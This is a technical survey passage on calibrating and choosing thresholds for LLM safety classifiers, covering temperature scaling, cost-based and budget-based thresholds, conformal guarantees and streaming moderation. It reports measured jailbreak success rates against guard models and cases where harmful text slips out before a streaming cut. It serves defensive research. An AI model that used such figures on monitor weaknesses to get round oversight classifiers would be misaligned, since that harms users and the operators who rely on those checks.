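WildGuard was the best of the six on prompts, but its F1 of 92.8% and ECE of 34.9%, mentioned earlier, are hard to reconcile. An F1 of 92.8% requires at least 86.6% of the verdicts to be correct. Overconfidence cannot add more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, which is at most 13.4 points here. At least 21.5 points would have to come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. The example is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence, because either WildGuard was mostly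 underconfident on these prompts or the two figures describe different sets of verdicts.

Lek and colleagues' newer comparison covers seven datasets, and LLaDA-Guard did best on every calibration measure.

| Measure (average) | LLaDA-Guard | Qwen3Guard 8B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, all seven datasets | 8.75% | 13.84% |
| Brier score, all seven datasets | 0.085 | 0.113 |
| Log loss, all seven datasets | 0.326 | 0.483 |
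| ECE, three sets of answers | 7.0% | 8.9% |

LLaDA-Guard's advantage is much smaller on answers, and on BeaverTails Qwen3Guard was better calibrated, with an ECE of 12.0% against 14.2%. Neither model had a correction fitted. Since a correction takes almost no computation, a fairer test would compare the two after Platt scaling on the same labelled answers. LLaDA-Guard's ECE also improved when it averaged over several selections of hidden tokens instead of using one, so some of its calibration comes from extra computation.

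### Why one temperature worked well in one study and badly in another

In Hu's tests, a single temperature reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

| Model | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% |
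| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% |

Temperature scaling helped far less in Liu and colleagues' tests. Averaged over their nine guard models, it lowered ECE on answers only from 21.3% to 19.8%, and it made MD-Judge's calibration worse. These models started with as much error as Hu's, so better initial calibration doesn't explain the smaller improvement.

The main reason is probably the data. Hu fitted and tested on random halves of the same collection, so both had the same mix of sources and the same base rate. Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on XSTest and then used it on every other dataset, including the answers. XSTest is a set of 450 short prompts, many of them harmless questions with alarming words, and a temperature that suits them may not suit long answers. The researchers report in their slides that validation data from the same domain give better results.

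They also limited T to at most 5. Five of Hu's six temperatures exceed this limit, although those models had no special training for moderation. The results for Llama Guard 3 suggest that both the limit and the use of XSTest to set T mattered. On BeaverTails, the temperature from XSTest lowered the model's ECE only from 32.3% to 31.2%. Pinneri and Louizos used a temperature of 5 on the same benchmark and lowered it from 25.6% to 17.4%. The XSTest temperature was evidently too low for these answers, and 5 may have been too low as well.

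But the transfer between datasets cannot be the whole explanation. Even on XSTest, where Liu and colleagues had fitted the temperatures, the average ECE of six guard models fell only from 15.6% to 11.1%. Some of the remaining error must be a kind that no temperature within the limit can correct. Differences between the guard models' policies and the benchmark's are a likely source. If a guard model scores a whole category of answers as safe and those answers are labelled harmful in the benchmark, they need higher scores. Temperature scaling can only shrink or stretch their existing scores.

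Temperature scaling has also worked on a dedicated output classifier. The small model that Na compared with a reasoning guard had an ECE of 4.3%, which a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. The reasoning guard gave 99.8% of its texts a probability of almost exactly 0 or 1. If a log file rounds these to 0 and 1, the scores calculated back from them are infinite, and dividing them by T changes nothing. An operator who might want to recalibrate later should therefore store the raw scores.

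Further training can also improve the probabilities, though it can make them worse. Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models to give the same score to different wordings of one answer. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, this lowered the ECE from 25.6% to 18.2%, and a temperature fitted afterwards lowered it to 11.8%. For Granite Guardian 8B, the same training raised the ECE from 8.7% to 13.0%, and a new temperature, this time below 1, then lowered it to 4.5%. The temperature therefore needs to be fitted again whenever a classifier's weights change.

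Hu's results are close to the best case, because the fitting and test data were random halves of the same collection, and live traffic seldom resembles the fitting data that closely. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) at Microsoft tested a harder case. They trained models to predict whether a guard model's verdict was correct, each time testing them on a dataset left out of the training. The best average ECE was 20.6% before any correction. The models were better at ranking verdicts by how likely they were to be correct, with AUROCs of up to 0.78. Faulkner and colleagues advise against reading such probabilities as estimates of accuracy in production, and recommend choosing the operating point from measured errors.

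## Setting the decision threshold

Even if the harm probability is perfectly calibrated, the operator still has to choose the threshold at which the system acts. They can base it on how bad each kind of error is, the share of harmless answers the system may flag, or the share of harmful answers it must catch. Many systems use 0.5 without any of this analysis.

### Why 0.5 is a poor default

Lek and colleagues tested the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma on SafeRLHF, a public set of labelled answers. It ranked the answers well, with an AUPRC of 90.9%, but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was 26.2%. If nearly all of its flags were correct, it caught only about 15% of the harmful answers. More than half of the answers in the set are harmful, so flagging every answer would have given an F1 of about 71%.

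Other guard models have the same problem. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, reports that F1 for Llama Guard 3 and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma peaked at thresholds around 0.1 and fell at higher thresholds.

Models' default decisions also differ widely in how they balance false positives against false negatives. On the same items, Hu found that Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Dedicated guard models mostly erred by missing harmful content. Llama Guard 3 flagged 5% of harmless items and missed 35% of harmful ones. ShieldGemma 9B flagged 4% and missed 50%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

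Some of these differences come from arbitrary details of the prompt. Hu's models answered (A) to flag an item and (B) to pass it. When Hu swapped the two letters and kept the threshold at 0.5, OLMo's false alarm rate on one set of prompts rose from 5% to 31% and its miss rate fell from 33% to 9%.

Lek and colleagues defend a threshold of 0.5 for comparing models, because the base rate needed to tune it is often unknown. That is fair for a benchmark, but an operator can estimate the base rate by labeling some of its own traffic.

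### Choosing by cost

Let C_false be the cost of flagging a harmless answer and C_miss the cost of passing a harmful one. For an answer with harm probability p, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false and passing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. An operator who finds it hard to quantify harm can ask how many harmless answers it would be willing to refuse to stop one harmful one. If the number is 50, a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm and the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02.

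| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | Equivalent score |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.091 | −2.30 |
| 50 | 0.020 | −3.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | −6.91 |

The 0.5 default is therefore correct when the two errors cost the same and the probabilities are calibrated.

The rule fails badly with uncalibrated probabilities. In the earlier example of a classifier trained on half-harmful data and used where 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful, the base-rate correction subtracts 6.91 from every score. The threshold of 0.02 is a corrected score of about −3.91, which corresponds to an original score of 3.00 and an original harm probability of about 0.95. If the operator forgets the correction and applies 0.02 to the original probabilities, the classifier flags a very large number of harmless answers.

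Costs can also help decide between two classifiers. Hu computes the expected cost per item as

R = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the base rate and λ is the cost of a miss in false alarms. The table applies this to two of Hu's models, with 5% of content harmful. The last column, which is not in Hu's comparison, shows a system that never flags anything.

| | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Flag nothing |
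|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 9.8% | 18.6% | 0% |
| Miss rate | 54.1% | 8.7% | 100% |
| Cost if λ = 1 | 0.120 | 0.181 | 0.050 |
| Cost if λ = 10 | 0.364 | 0.220 | 0.500 |

OLMo has a lower expected loss than Qwen when a miss and a false alarm count equally, and Qwen has the lower loss when a miss counts 10 times as much. Their losses are equal at a ratio of about 3.7. As the last column shows, OLMo does better than flagging nothing only if a miss counts as much as more than about 4.1 false alarms, and at those ratios Qwen does better still. Qwen beats OLMo whenever OLMo beats flagging nothing, whatever the base rate, because both comparisons depend only on λπ/(1 − π). An operator should therefore never choose OLMo with these error rates, although Hu concludes that it is the better choice when harmful content is rare. Hu compared the models only at their default decisions, so a different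 threshold might make OLMo useful. A fairer test would calibrate each model and set its threshold according to how much each type of error counts.

### Choosing by a false alarm budget

An operator who can't say how much worse it is to miss a harmful answer than to flag a harmless one may still know what share of harmless answers it is acceptable to flag. Setting the threshold then requires only a sample of harmless traffic. The operator scores the answers, sorts the scores from highest to lowest, and puts the threshold where the allowed share lies above it. With 10,000 harmless answers and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. The scores don't need to be calibrated, because the method uses only their order.

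Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds without labels by limiting refusals to 0.1% of WildChat, a set of public conversations. This works if ordinary conversations contain very little of the weapons content the classifier is meant to catch. Any harmful conversations refused in the sample count toward the 0.1%, which makes the threshold somewhat too high. WildChat also only roughly predicted the refusal rate in production, where systems with these thresholds refused less than 0.1% of traffic.

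A classifier with a higher F1 can catch fewer harmful answers once false positives are capped. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier of the same name from the company Reflection for reviewing logged conversations. At default settings, the general-purpose model GLM-5.3-Flash had the second-highest F1 on answers, 81.3%. When each model could flag at most 5% of safe answers, GLM caught only 48.3% of the harmful ones. Shieldstral, which had a lower F1, caught 65.7%, and Iris Content Guard caught 93.2%. The researchers built both Iris Content Guard and the benchmark, so its lead may be smaller on other data. A 5% limit suits a team that samples its logs, but a live assistant with that limit could interrupt up to 50,000 of every million harmless answers.

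GLM does poorly because its scores cluster near 0 and 1, like those of the reasoning classifiers described earlier. Tied scores can push the false alarm rate far above its target. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was malicious, and it gave only 11 distinct values across the whole collection. They chose a threshold on validation emails to allow 1% false alarms, but it produced 4.0% on the test emails. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, so chance alone would rarely shift a rate of 1% by more than half a percentage point. More likely, the 1% cutoff fell inside a large block of emails with the same score, and the rule flagged the whole block.

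A stricter procedure raised the threshold, which cut false alarms to 0.8% but lowered recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, which gave 10 distinct values, the same procedure cut recall from 88.7% to 56.4%. When Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o vary its answers and averaged three stated probabilities per email, the number of distinct values rose from 33 to 105 and recall rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, with false alarms still near 0.5%. Before relying on a budget, an operator should count the distinct scores near the threshold and write down whether the system flags an answer whose score equals the threshold.

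### Choosing by required recall

The operator can instead set the threshold using the scores of harmful answers. With 200 such answers and a required recall of 95%, the operator puts the threshold just below the 190th highest score. This threshold also determines the false alarm rate, which the operator has to measure separately.

This method suits the first stage of a cascade, where a false alarm only triggers a second check. In one of their two-stage systems, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. This sent about 10% of traffic to the second classifier, which would have been too large a share to refuse outright.

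The harmful answers used to measure recall usually come from red teams or from a language model told to write them, so the measured recall applies only to harm of that kind. A threshold set to meet a false alarm budget has much better evidence behind it, because real harmless traffic is plentiful.

### The arithmetic when harm is rare

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

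| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless answers | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of about 1,090 flags are correct, a precision of 8%. Better recall would hardly help, since catching all 100 harmful answers would raise precision only to 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%.

A classifier with a precision of 8% can still be useful. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as 50, the 100 harmful answers would add up to 5,000 units without a classifier. With it, the total is 1,500 units, 500 from the ten misses and 1,000 from the false alarms. Lowering the threshold further reduces the total as long as more than one in 51 of the additional flagged answers is harmful. The overall precision doesn't show whether this is the case, because answers just above the threshold are much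 less likely to be harmful than those far above it.

Because precision is low, a flag is not proof of wrongdoing. If every flag came from a different user, an operator that suspended every user with a flagged answer would punish about eleven innocent users for each guilty one.

A second classifier that checks the flagged answers can raise precision substantially. If it clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the correct flags, about 50 false alarms and 86 harmful answers remain, so precision rises to 63% while overall recall falls from 90% to about 86%. The second classifier will probably do less well than its own test results suggest, because the first classifier has already misclassified every harmless answer that reaches it.

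### Sending the doubtful cases to people

The second check can also be a person. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a rule that accepts a moderation model's verdict if it is likely enough to be correct and otherwise sends the item to a human reviewer. The rule compares the cost of an undetected error with the cost of a review, which is the reviewer's time multiplied by an hourly rate. If an error costs $20 and a review costs $1, a review is worth paying for when the verdict has more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

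When misses and false alarms have different costs, the same reasoning gives two thresholds. If reviewers are always right, a review is the cheapest choice when

C_review / C_miss < p < 1 − C_review / C_false

Suppose a review has a loss of 1, a false alarm 5 and a miss 250. The system should then pass answers with a harm probability below 0.004, block those above 0.8 and send the rest to human reviewers. This review range extends much further below 0.5 than above it, so an operator who reviewed only answers between 0.3 and 0.7 would pass many that should be reviewed. If the user has to wait for the reviewer, the loss from a review must include the delay, which narrows the range.

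Human review of a model's least confident verdicts helps only if the model's errors are among them. Hu sorted each model's verdicts by confidence and measured the error rate on those that remained after the least confident went to reviewers.

| Model | No review | 20% reviewed | 50% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
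| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

The least confident fifth of Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts contained about 57% of its errors. For OLMo, the least confident fifth contained about 28%, hardly better than the 20% expected from a random fifth, even though OLMo had the lowest overall calibration error of Hu's ranked models. Temperature scaling cannot raise these percentages, because it doesn't change the order of the verdicts by confidence.

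Few operators could review a fifth of their traffic. With a million answers a day and three minutes per review, that would take 10,000 hours of work a day. Reviewing only the 1,090 flagged answers in the rare-harm example would take about 55 hours. In practice, the number of available reviewers often determines the lower threshold, even when weighing the consequences of each decision would favor a different value.

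### Separate thresholds for separate harms

A single threshold flags an insult and a recipe for nerve gas at the same score. Iris Content Guard scores each of 14 harm categories separately, and Ovalle and colleagues suggest that teams can use different thresholds and review actions for different harms. They describe the default of 0.5 as a starting point. Their results on user requests show why a common threshold can be a poor fit. At the 5% budget, the classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests overall but only 61.1% of those about chemical weapons, where a miss could be most serious.

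Separate thresholds for each category can quickly use up a false alarm budget, because an answer is blocked if it crosses any one of them. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fraud against AI agents that spend money, gives an example with seven detectors. Each flagged 10% of clean cases, and together they sent 47% to review. Independent detectors would have flagged 52%, so the false alarms overlapped only slightly more than they would by chance. *Agentic Commerce Bench* therefore applied the budget to the combined score.

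Dividing the false alarm budget equally among categories keeps the total within the limit, but each category then needs a very low rate. Keeping the total below 0.1% across 14 categories would limit each one to about 0.007%, or one false alarm in 14,000 harmless answers. An equal split also allows the same false alarm rate for insults as for chemical weapons.

A better approach is to set each threshold by how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and then move all the thresholds together. Suppose missing an answer about chemical weapons is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and missing an insult is as bad as two. The score thresholds are then −6.91 and −0.69. If the combined false alarm rate is too high, the operator adds the same amount to both thresholds and measures the rate again. Adding 2, for example, raises them to −4.91 and 1.31, which correspond to harm probabilities of about 0.007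 and 0.79. Adding the same amount to every threshold increases the weight of a false alarm by the same factor in every category, so the categories keep their relative importance. This approach requires calibrated scores in each category, and rare categories may have too few harmful examples to calibrate them well.

### How many test answers are enough

A measured false alarm rate of zero may mean only that the test was small. If the true rate is f, the probability of no false alarms in n independent harmless answers is (1 − f)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is under 0.1%, this probability has to be at most 5% when f = 0.001. That requires

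n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

so the operator needs 2,995 harmless answers without a single false alarm. A convenient approximation is 3 divided by the target rate.

Even a good classifier can easily fail that test. One with an actual false alarm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 2,995 answers. A larger test can allow some false alarms and still support the same conclusion.

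| Harmless answers tested | False alarms allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 30,000 | 20 | 92% |

Ten false alarms in 10,000 harmless answers give a measured rate of 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With a million harmless answers a day, that is about 500 to 1,800 false alarms a day. These figures assume that the answers are independent, and ten rewordings of one question provide much less information than ten unrelated questions.

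Recall is hard to measure because harmful answers are scarce. If a classifier catches 45 of 50 harmful answers, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an operator would have to label about 500,000 randomly sampled answers from live traffic to find 50 harmful ones. Labelling more of the high-scoring answers reduces the work, but the operator still needs a sample from below the threshold to estimate how many harmful answers the classifier missed.

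### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold that limits the expected error rate without assuming anything about the distribution of the scores. The method comes from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). It needs labelled examples that the classifier did not train on, and a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. For missed harm, the loss is 1 if a harmful answer passes and 0 if the system flags it. Lowering the threshold can only reduce this loss. If the operator wants a miss rate of at most α and has n harmful answers, the rule is to take the highest threshold for which

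(number of misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 harmful answers and a target of 10%, the threshold can miss up to nine of them. If the next harmful answer is no different in kind from these, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The threshold misses it only if it is one of the ten lowest, which has a chance of at most 10%. The method is also not very wasteful. *ReCIRC* (2026) gives a lower bound on the expected loss that holds under mild conditions and is 8% here.

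The same calculation works for false alarms, with harmless answers in place of harmful ones. It also sets a minimum sample size, because 1/(n + 1) has to be at most α even when the sample contains no false alarms. A limit of 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 harmless answers. With fewer, only a threshold that flags nothing satisfies the rule.

The guarantee is an average over all the samples that the operator might have drawn. With 99 harmful answers, the true miss rate at the chosen threshold will typically be about 3 percentage points above or below 10%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that this particular threshold has a miss rate under 10% can allow only four misses in the 99 instead of nine. This stricter rule lowers the threshold, which causes more false alarms.

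In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) apply the method to guard models in multi-turn conversations. They collect conversations in which an attacker tries to jailbreak a language model, mark the first harmful answer in each, and choose a threshold on the guard's score. The guarantee limits the share of attacks in which the user sees at least one harmful answer. Across 78 combinations of dataset, guard model and setting, they found no violations beyond what chance would explain. The guarantee also held in tests with only 15 to 60 calibration conversations. With 15, however, the lowest attack success rate the method can guarantee without stopping every conversation is 1/16, or about 6%.

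A guarantee does not improve a weak classifier. Zhang and colleagues also measured how many attacks succeeded when the system was allowed to stop 5% of harmless conversations. With attack prompts written by people and a model instructed to comply readily, 47.2% succeeded against their best combination of scores and 56.2% against the best guard model alone. An operator could still limit the success rate of such attacks to 10%, but the system would then stop many more harmless conversations.

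The argument assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Zhang and colleagues point out that the conversations have to be exchangeable, but the turns within each conversation don't. The condition would hold if a company picked its red teams at random from a pool and then faced attackers from the same pool. Real attackers don't come from such a pool, and they invent new methods. When the researchers calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, the guarantee held in most cases but not all.

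Harmless traffic changes too, usually unintentionally. Bista and colleagues calibrated an email classifier to a 1% false-alarm limit on legitimate messages from one public collection, then measured 2.1% false alarms on another. They note that if the total variation distance between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ, is ε, the bound on false alarms rises from α to α + ε. For a limit of 0.1%, a difference of one percentage point raises the bound to 1.1%, which is useless. Strict limits therefore need calibration data from the operator's own recent traffic.

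With a 1% limit, the average false alarm rate in Bista and colleagues' tests was 0.6% for every sample size, but individual results varied by about 0.6 percentage points with 100 legitimate emails and 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend at least 1,000. Conformal calibration is most useful to an operator with plenty of harmless traffic that changes little over time. When the limit is on missed attacks, the result is better treated as a measurement on known attacks, since it may not hold for future ones.

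### When the threshold fits the test too well

Choosing a threshold is a form of training, so it can overfit. If an operator tries 40 thresholds on a test set and reports the best result, part of that result is luck. The operator can avoid this by choosing the threshold on one set of answers and measuring its performance on another.

Lenin and colleagues measured two versions of this effect for HaloGuard 2.0. Giving each benchmark its own best threshold inflated average F1 by about three points, while choosing one rule for all six benchmarks inflated it by only about 0.3 points. Most of the three-point gain therefore probably reflects real differences between the benchmarks, such as their base rates and labelling policies. The gain still doesn't belong in a fair comparison, because in deployment there is no way to tell which benchmark an answer resembles. Three points is more than the gap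 between many competing guard models, so a reader comparing F1 figures should check whether each model used the same threshold on every benchmark.

The researchers also advise setting a separate threshold for each of their two models, because the English model makes more misses than false alarms and the multilingual model does the reverse. The multilingual model made 1,482 false alarms and 360 misses, but only because five-sixths of its test answers are harmless. Its false alarm rate, 6.1%, is lower than its miss rate, 7.5%. The advice is sound, but an operator who raised the threshold because of those counts would be correcting for the mix of answers in the benchmark. The error rates, the share of harmful answers in live traffic and the harm done by each kind of error are a better guide.

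## Deciding while the answer is still being written

Chat assistants show users each token almost as soon as the model writes it. If the classifier waits for the complete answer, the user may have read the harmful part before the classifier scores it. The company could withhold the answer until the classifier has checked all of it, but the user would see nothing until the model finished writing. A streaming classifier instead scores the partial answer repeatedly as the model writes, and the system stops the model the first time a score exceeds the threshold.

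*FreoStream* (2026) defines such a classifier as a function that takes the prompt, the earlier tokens and the newest token, and returns either "continue" or "block". Its input doesn't include the rest of the answer. Lenin and colleagues give the example of an answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. Blocking here will cut off some chemistry students, while waiting will reveal the start of some procedures. A block is also final, even if the next sentence would have shown that the answer was harmless.

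Classifiers lose some accuracy when they judge unfinished text. The open guard model Qwen3Guard has one version that judges complete answers and another that scores every token, and *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) calls the difference modest. For the 4-billion-parameter models, average F1 on Lenin and colleagues' six sets of answers is 83.6% for complete answers and 81.0% for streaming. Part of this loss is avoidable. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier streaming systems often used classifiers trained only on complete answers, which do worse on fragments.

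### Five hundred chances of a false alarm

Suppose each token of a harmless answer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold. For an answer of 500 tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^500 = 0.00499

or about 0.5%. That is five times a budget of one harmless answer in a thousand. The calculation treats tokens as independent, which gives almost the highest possible figure. Neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context, so high scores tend to come in clusters. If false alarms came in runs of ten tokens, the same rate per token would affect only about 0.05% of answers.

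An operator can set the threshold using the highest score in each harmless test answer, which avoids having to guess how much the scores cluster. The test answers should be as long as the real ones. If each token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a false alarm, a 2,000-token answer has up to a 2% chance of one, so a threshold chosen on short chats may be far too low for an assistant that writes long reports.

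Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, measured the effect of repeated checks by running several classifiers at the end of every sentence. They counted a false alarm if a classifier flagged a harmless text at any of these points. The table shows results on their own test set, StreamSafe, in which each text includes the reasoning the model wrote before its answer.

| Classifier | F1 on complete texts | Harmless texts flagged at any point |
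|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 91.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, complete-answer version | 95.3% | 45.4% |
| WildGuard | 95.4% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 95.8% | 7.4% |
| SentGuard | 98.7% | 4.8% |

A classifier that looks excellent on complete texts can therefore be useless on a stream. The number of checks is one cause. Another is that reasoning about a harmful request often discusses the harm before the model declines, and WildGuard's training data did not include such fragments. But even on BeaverTails, which has short answers and no reasoning, WildGuard flagged 23.8% of harmless answers at some point.

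Training SentGuard on unfinished texts as well as complete ones raised the share of harmful answers it caught by the end of the first sentence from 53.9% to 83.5% on WildGuardTest. A lower threshold would also catch more at every sentence, so the gains at later sentences don't rule out a mere shift in the threshold, although Yu and colleagues argue that they do. The comparison also lacks false alarm rates. The finished model's low false alarm rates are better evidence that the training works.

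### Averaging neighbouring scores

As mentioned earlier, Cunningham and colleagues smooth their probe's scores during training by averaging them over 16 tokens:

average at t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

In use, they switch to an exponential moving average, m_t = a × z_t + (1 − a) × m_(t−1), where a is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. This works in much the same way, but the system stores only one number per answer instead of the last 16 scores.

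Smoothing delays the flag. If the scores jump from −2 to 4 when harm begins, and the threshold is a score of 0.85 (a harm probability of 0.7), the 16-token average after k harmful tokens is −2 + 6k/16, which passes the threshold at the eighth token. An exponential average with a = 2/17, which gives the scores the same average age, passes it at the sixth. A longer window would remove more stray peaks but let more harmful text through. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, a window of about 16 tokens let fewer attacks succeed than shorter or longer windows did.

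Another approach is to build the memory into the classifier. *PGuard* (2026), a report from Alibaba, compares probes that judge each token's activations separately with probes that also use running averages of earlier activations. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the running averages raised average F1 on answers from 81.5% to 85.8% and cut false alarms on harmless answers to alarming questions from 7.1% to 4.5%. High scores also lasted longer with running averages. About 93% of the answers those probes flagged had at least 50 consecutive tokens above 0.5, compared with 60% to 69% for the probes without them. This steadiness is weaker evidence for running averages than the F1 gain, because an averaged score changes slowly whether it is right or wrong.

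PGuard can also report a score only every tenth token but still update its memory at every token. This reduces the number of score checks from 500 to 50 and delays a flag by at most nine tokens. False alarms won't fall tenfold if high scores last for dozens of tokens.

### Two answers with the same opening

Smoothing doesn't solve the labelling problem described earlier. If a harmful answer and a harmless one share a harmless opening, and every token has the label of its whole exchange, ordinary cross-entropy pushes the harm probability towards 0.5 throughout that opening.

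Suppose two 40-token answers about cleaning a bathroom share their first 20 tokens, which are about wearing gloves and opening a window. Answer A then recommends mixing two products that together give off a poisonous gas, and its label is 1. Answer B recommends rinsing between products, and its label is 0. If the training answers with this opening were split evenly between the two kinds, the classifier would learn to score the opening 0.5. If three quarters were like A, it would learn 0.75, and a threshold of 0.7 would stop every such answer during the opening, including harmless ones like B.

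Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token by its smoothed score s_t:

L = sum over t of w_t × cross-entropy(y, sigmoid(s_t))

w_t = e^(s_t/τ) / (sum of e^(s/τ) over all scored tokens)

The constant τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and the researchers set it to 1. With a very large τ, every token would count equally. Here is the loss for the two answers, with made-up smoothed scores.

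| Answer and smoothed scores | Equal weights | Weighted by score |
|---|---|---|
| A (harmful): 20 tokens at −3, then 20 at 4 | 1.53 | 0.02 |
| B (harmless): 40 tokens at −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B (harmless): 39 tokens at −3, one at 4 | 0.15 | 3.88 |

The scores for A in the first row are what a streaming classifier should produce, low during the opening and high once the harm begins. Equal weights penalise the classifier heavily for the low scores. With the new weights, the opening receives less than 0.1% of the total weight, so the loss is almost zero. In the last row, one high score in a harmless answer barely affects the loss when all tokens count equally, but it dominates the weighted loss, which is appropriate because one flag is enough to end the answer.

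The weights come from the probe's own scores, so nothing in this loss marks where harm begins. A probe could learn to give a high score to an early phrase that often precedes harmful text. Only harmless answers containing the same phrase would correct this, so the training data still needs pairs like A and B. In tests on red-teaming exchanges, fewer attacks succeeded when the probe was trained with either smoothing or weighting, and the fewest succeeded when it was trained with both.

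The first streaming classifier of this kind, in *Constitutional Classifiers*, was a fine-tuned language model with an added linear layer that predicted the label of the full answer at every token. Its loss was the sum of the cross-entropy over all tokens, plus a multiple of the usual language-modelling loss to keep training stable. The researchers considered defining the prediction as either the probability at the current token or the highest probability so far. The second definition reflects how the system works, since it cannot undo a block. If the probabilities at three successive tokens are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, the highest so far are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8.

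Using the highest probability so far partly solves the problem of the shared opening. If B never scores higher later, it pushes the opening's score down at all 40 tokens, while A pushes it up only at the first 20. The gradients then cancel when 40p = 20(1 − p), so p falls from 0.5 to 1/3. But only the highest-scoring token receives a gradient, which can make training unstable. The researchers therefore started with the current probability and shifted gradually to the highest one over the first three quarters of training. Cunningham and colleagues later tried both the highest-so-far loss and the gradual version on probes, and their weighted loss did better than either.

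Streaming also constrained the design of the first system. The researchers found that an output classifier that generated its verdict as text was more accurate than one with the added layer, but they chose the layer because it made token-by-token scoring simpler.

### One very high score or two fairly high ones

HaloGuard 2.0 learns from onset labels, so it doesn't have to infer where harm begins from a label for the whole answer. It still needs a rule for turning a series of probabilities into one decision. Lenin and colleagues stop the answer at the first token where

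p_t ≥ 0.975, or both p_t and p_(t−1) ≥ 0.70

| Harm probabilities, token by token | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.98 | stops at the second token |
| 0.40, 0.65, 0.74, 0.78 | stops at the fourth token |
| 0.20, 0.90, 0.30, 0.85, 0.25 | continues |

The single-token condition catches very short harmful answers, such as a wrong "Yes" when a user asks whether two cleaning products are safe to mix. The two-token condition catches text that gradually becomes harmful without any one token standing out. In the third row, isolated peaks of 0.90 and 0.85 do not stop the answer, although a plain threshold of 0.70 would have stopped it at the first peak.

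A rule that requires ten high scores in a row would ignore more stray peaks, but it could never catch "Yes", however high the score, because the answer ends too soon. An average that requires a full window has the same problem. Lenin and colleagues warn that F1 will not reveal this, because most benchmarks contain few short harmful answers. They therefore accepted a rule for their English model only if it could stop a harmful answer of one to three tokens. Their multilingual model doesn't meet this standard because it requires three consecutive probabilities of at least 0.675, so one- and two-token answers always pass.

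An operator who wants the steadier scores of a longer window could add a separate check when the answer ends. If the answer is shorter than the window, the system can average the scores it has and compare that average with the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do the same in training with texts shorter than 16 tokens.

### What the user has read before the cut

An output classifier can correctly flag an answer but do so too late, after the harmful part has been written. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a test of this on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7% when it scored complete outputs. For each attempt that only the output classifier stopped, the researchers cut the answer at the first token where the score exceeded the threshold. A language model then compared the remaining text with an answer from a model without safeguards. It rated 117 of the shortened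 answers harmful, so the cut came too late in 1.17% of all attempts.

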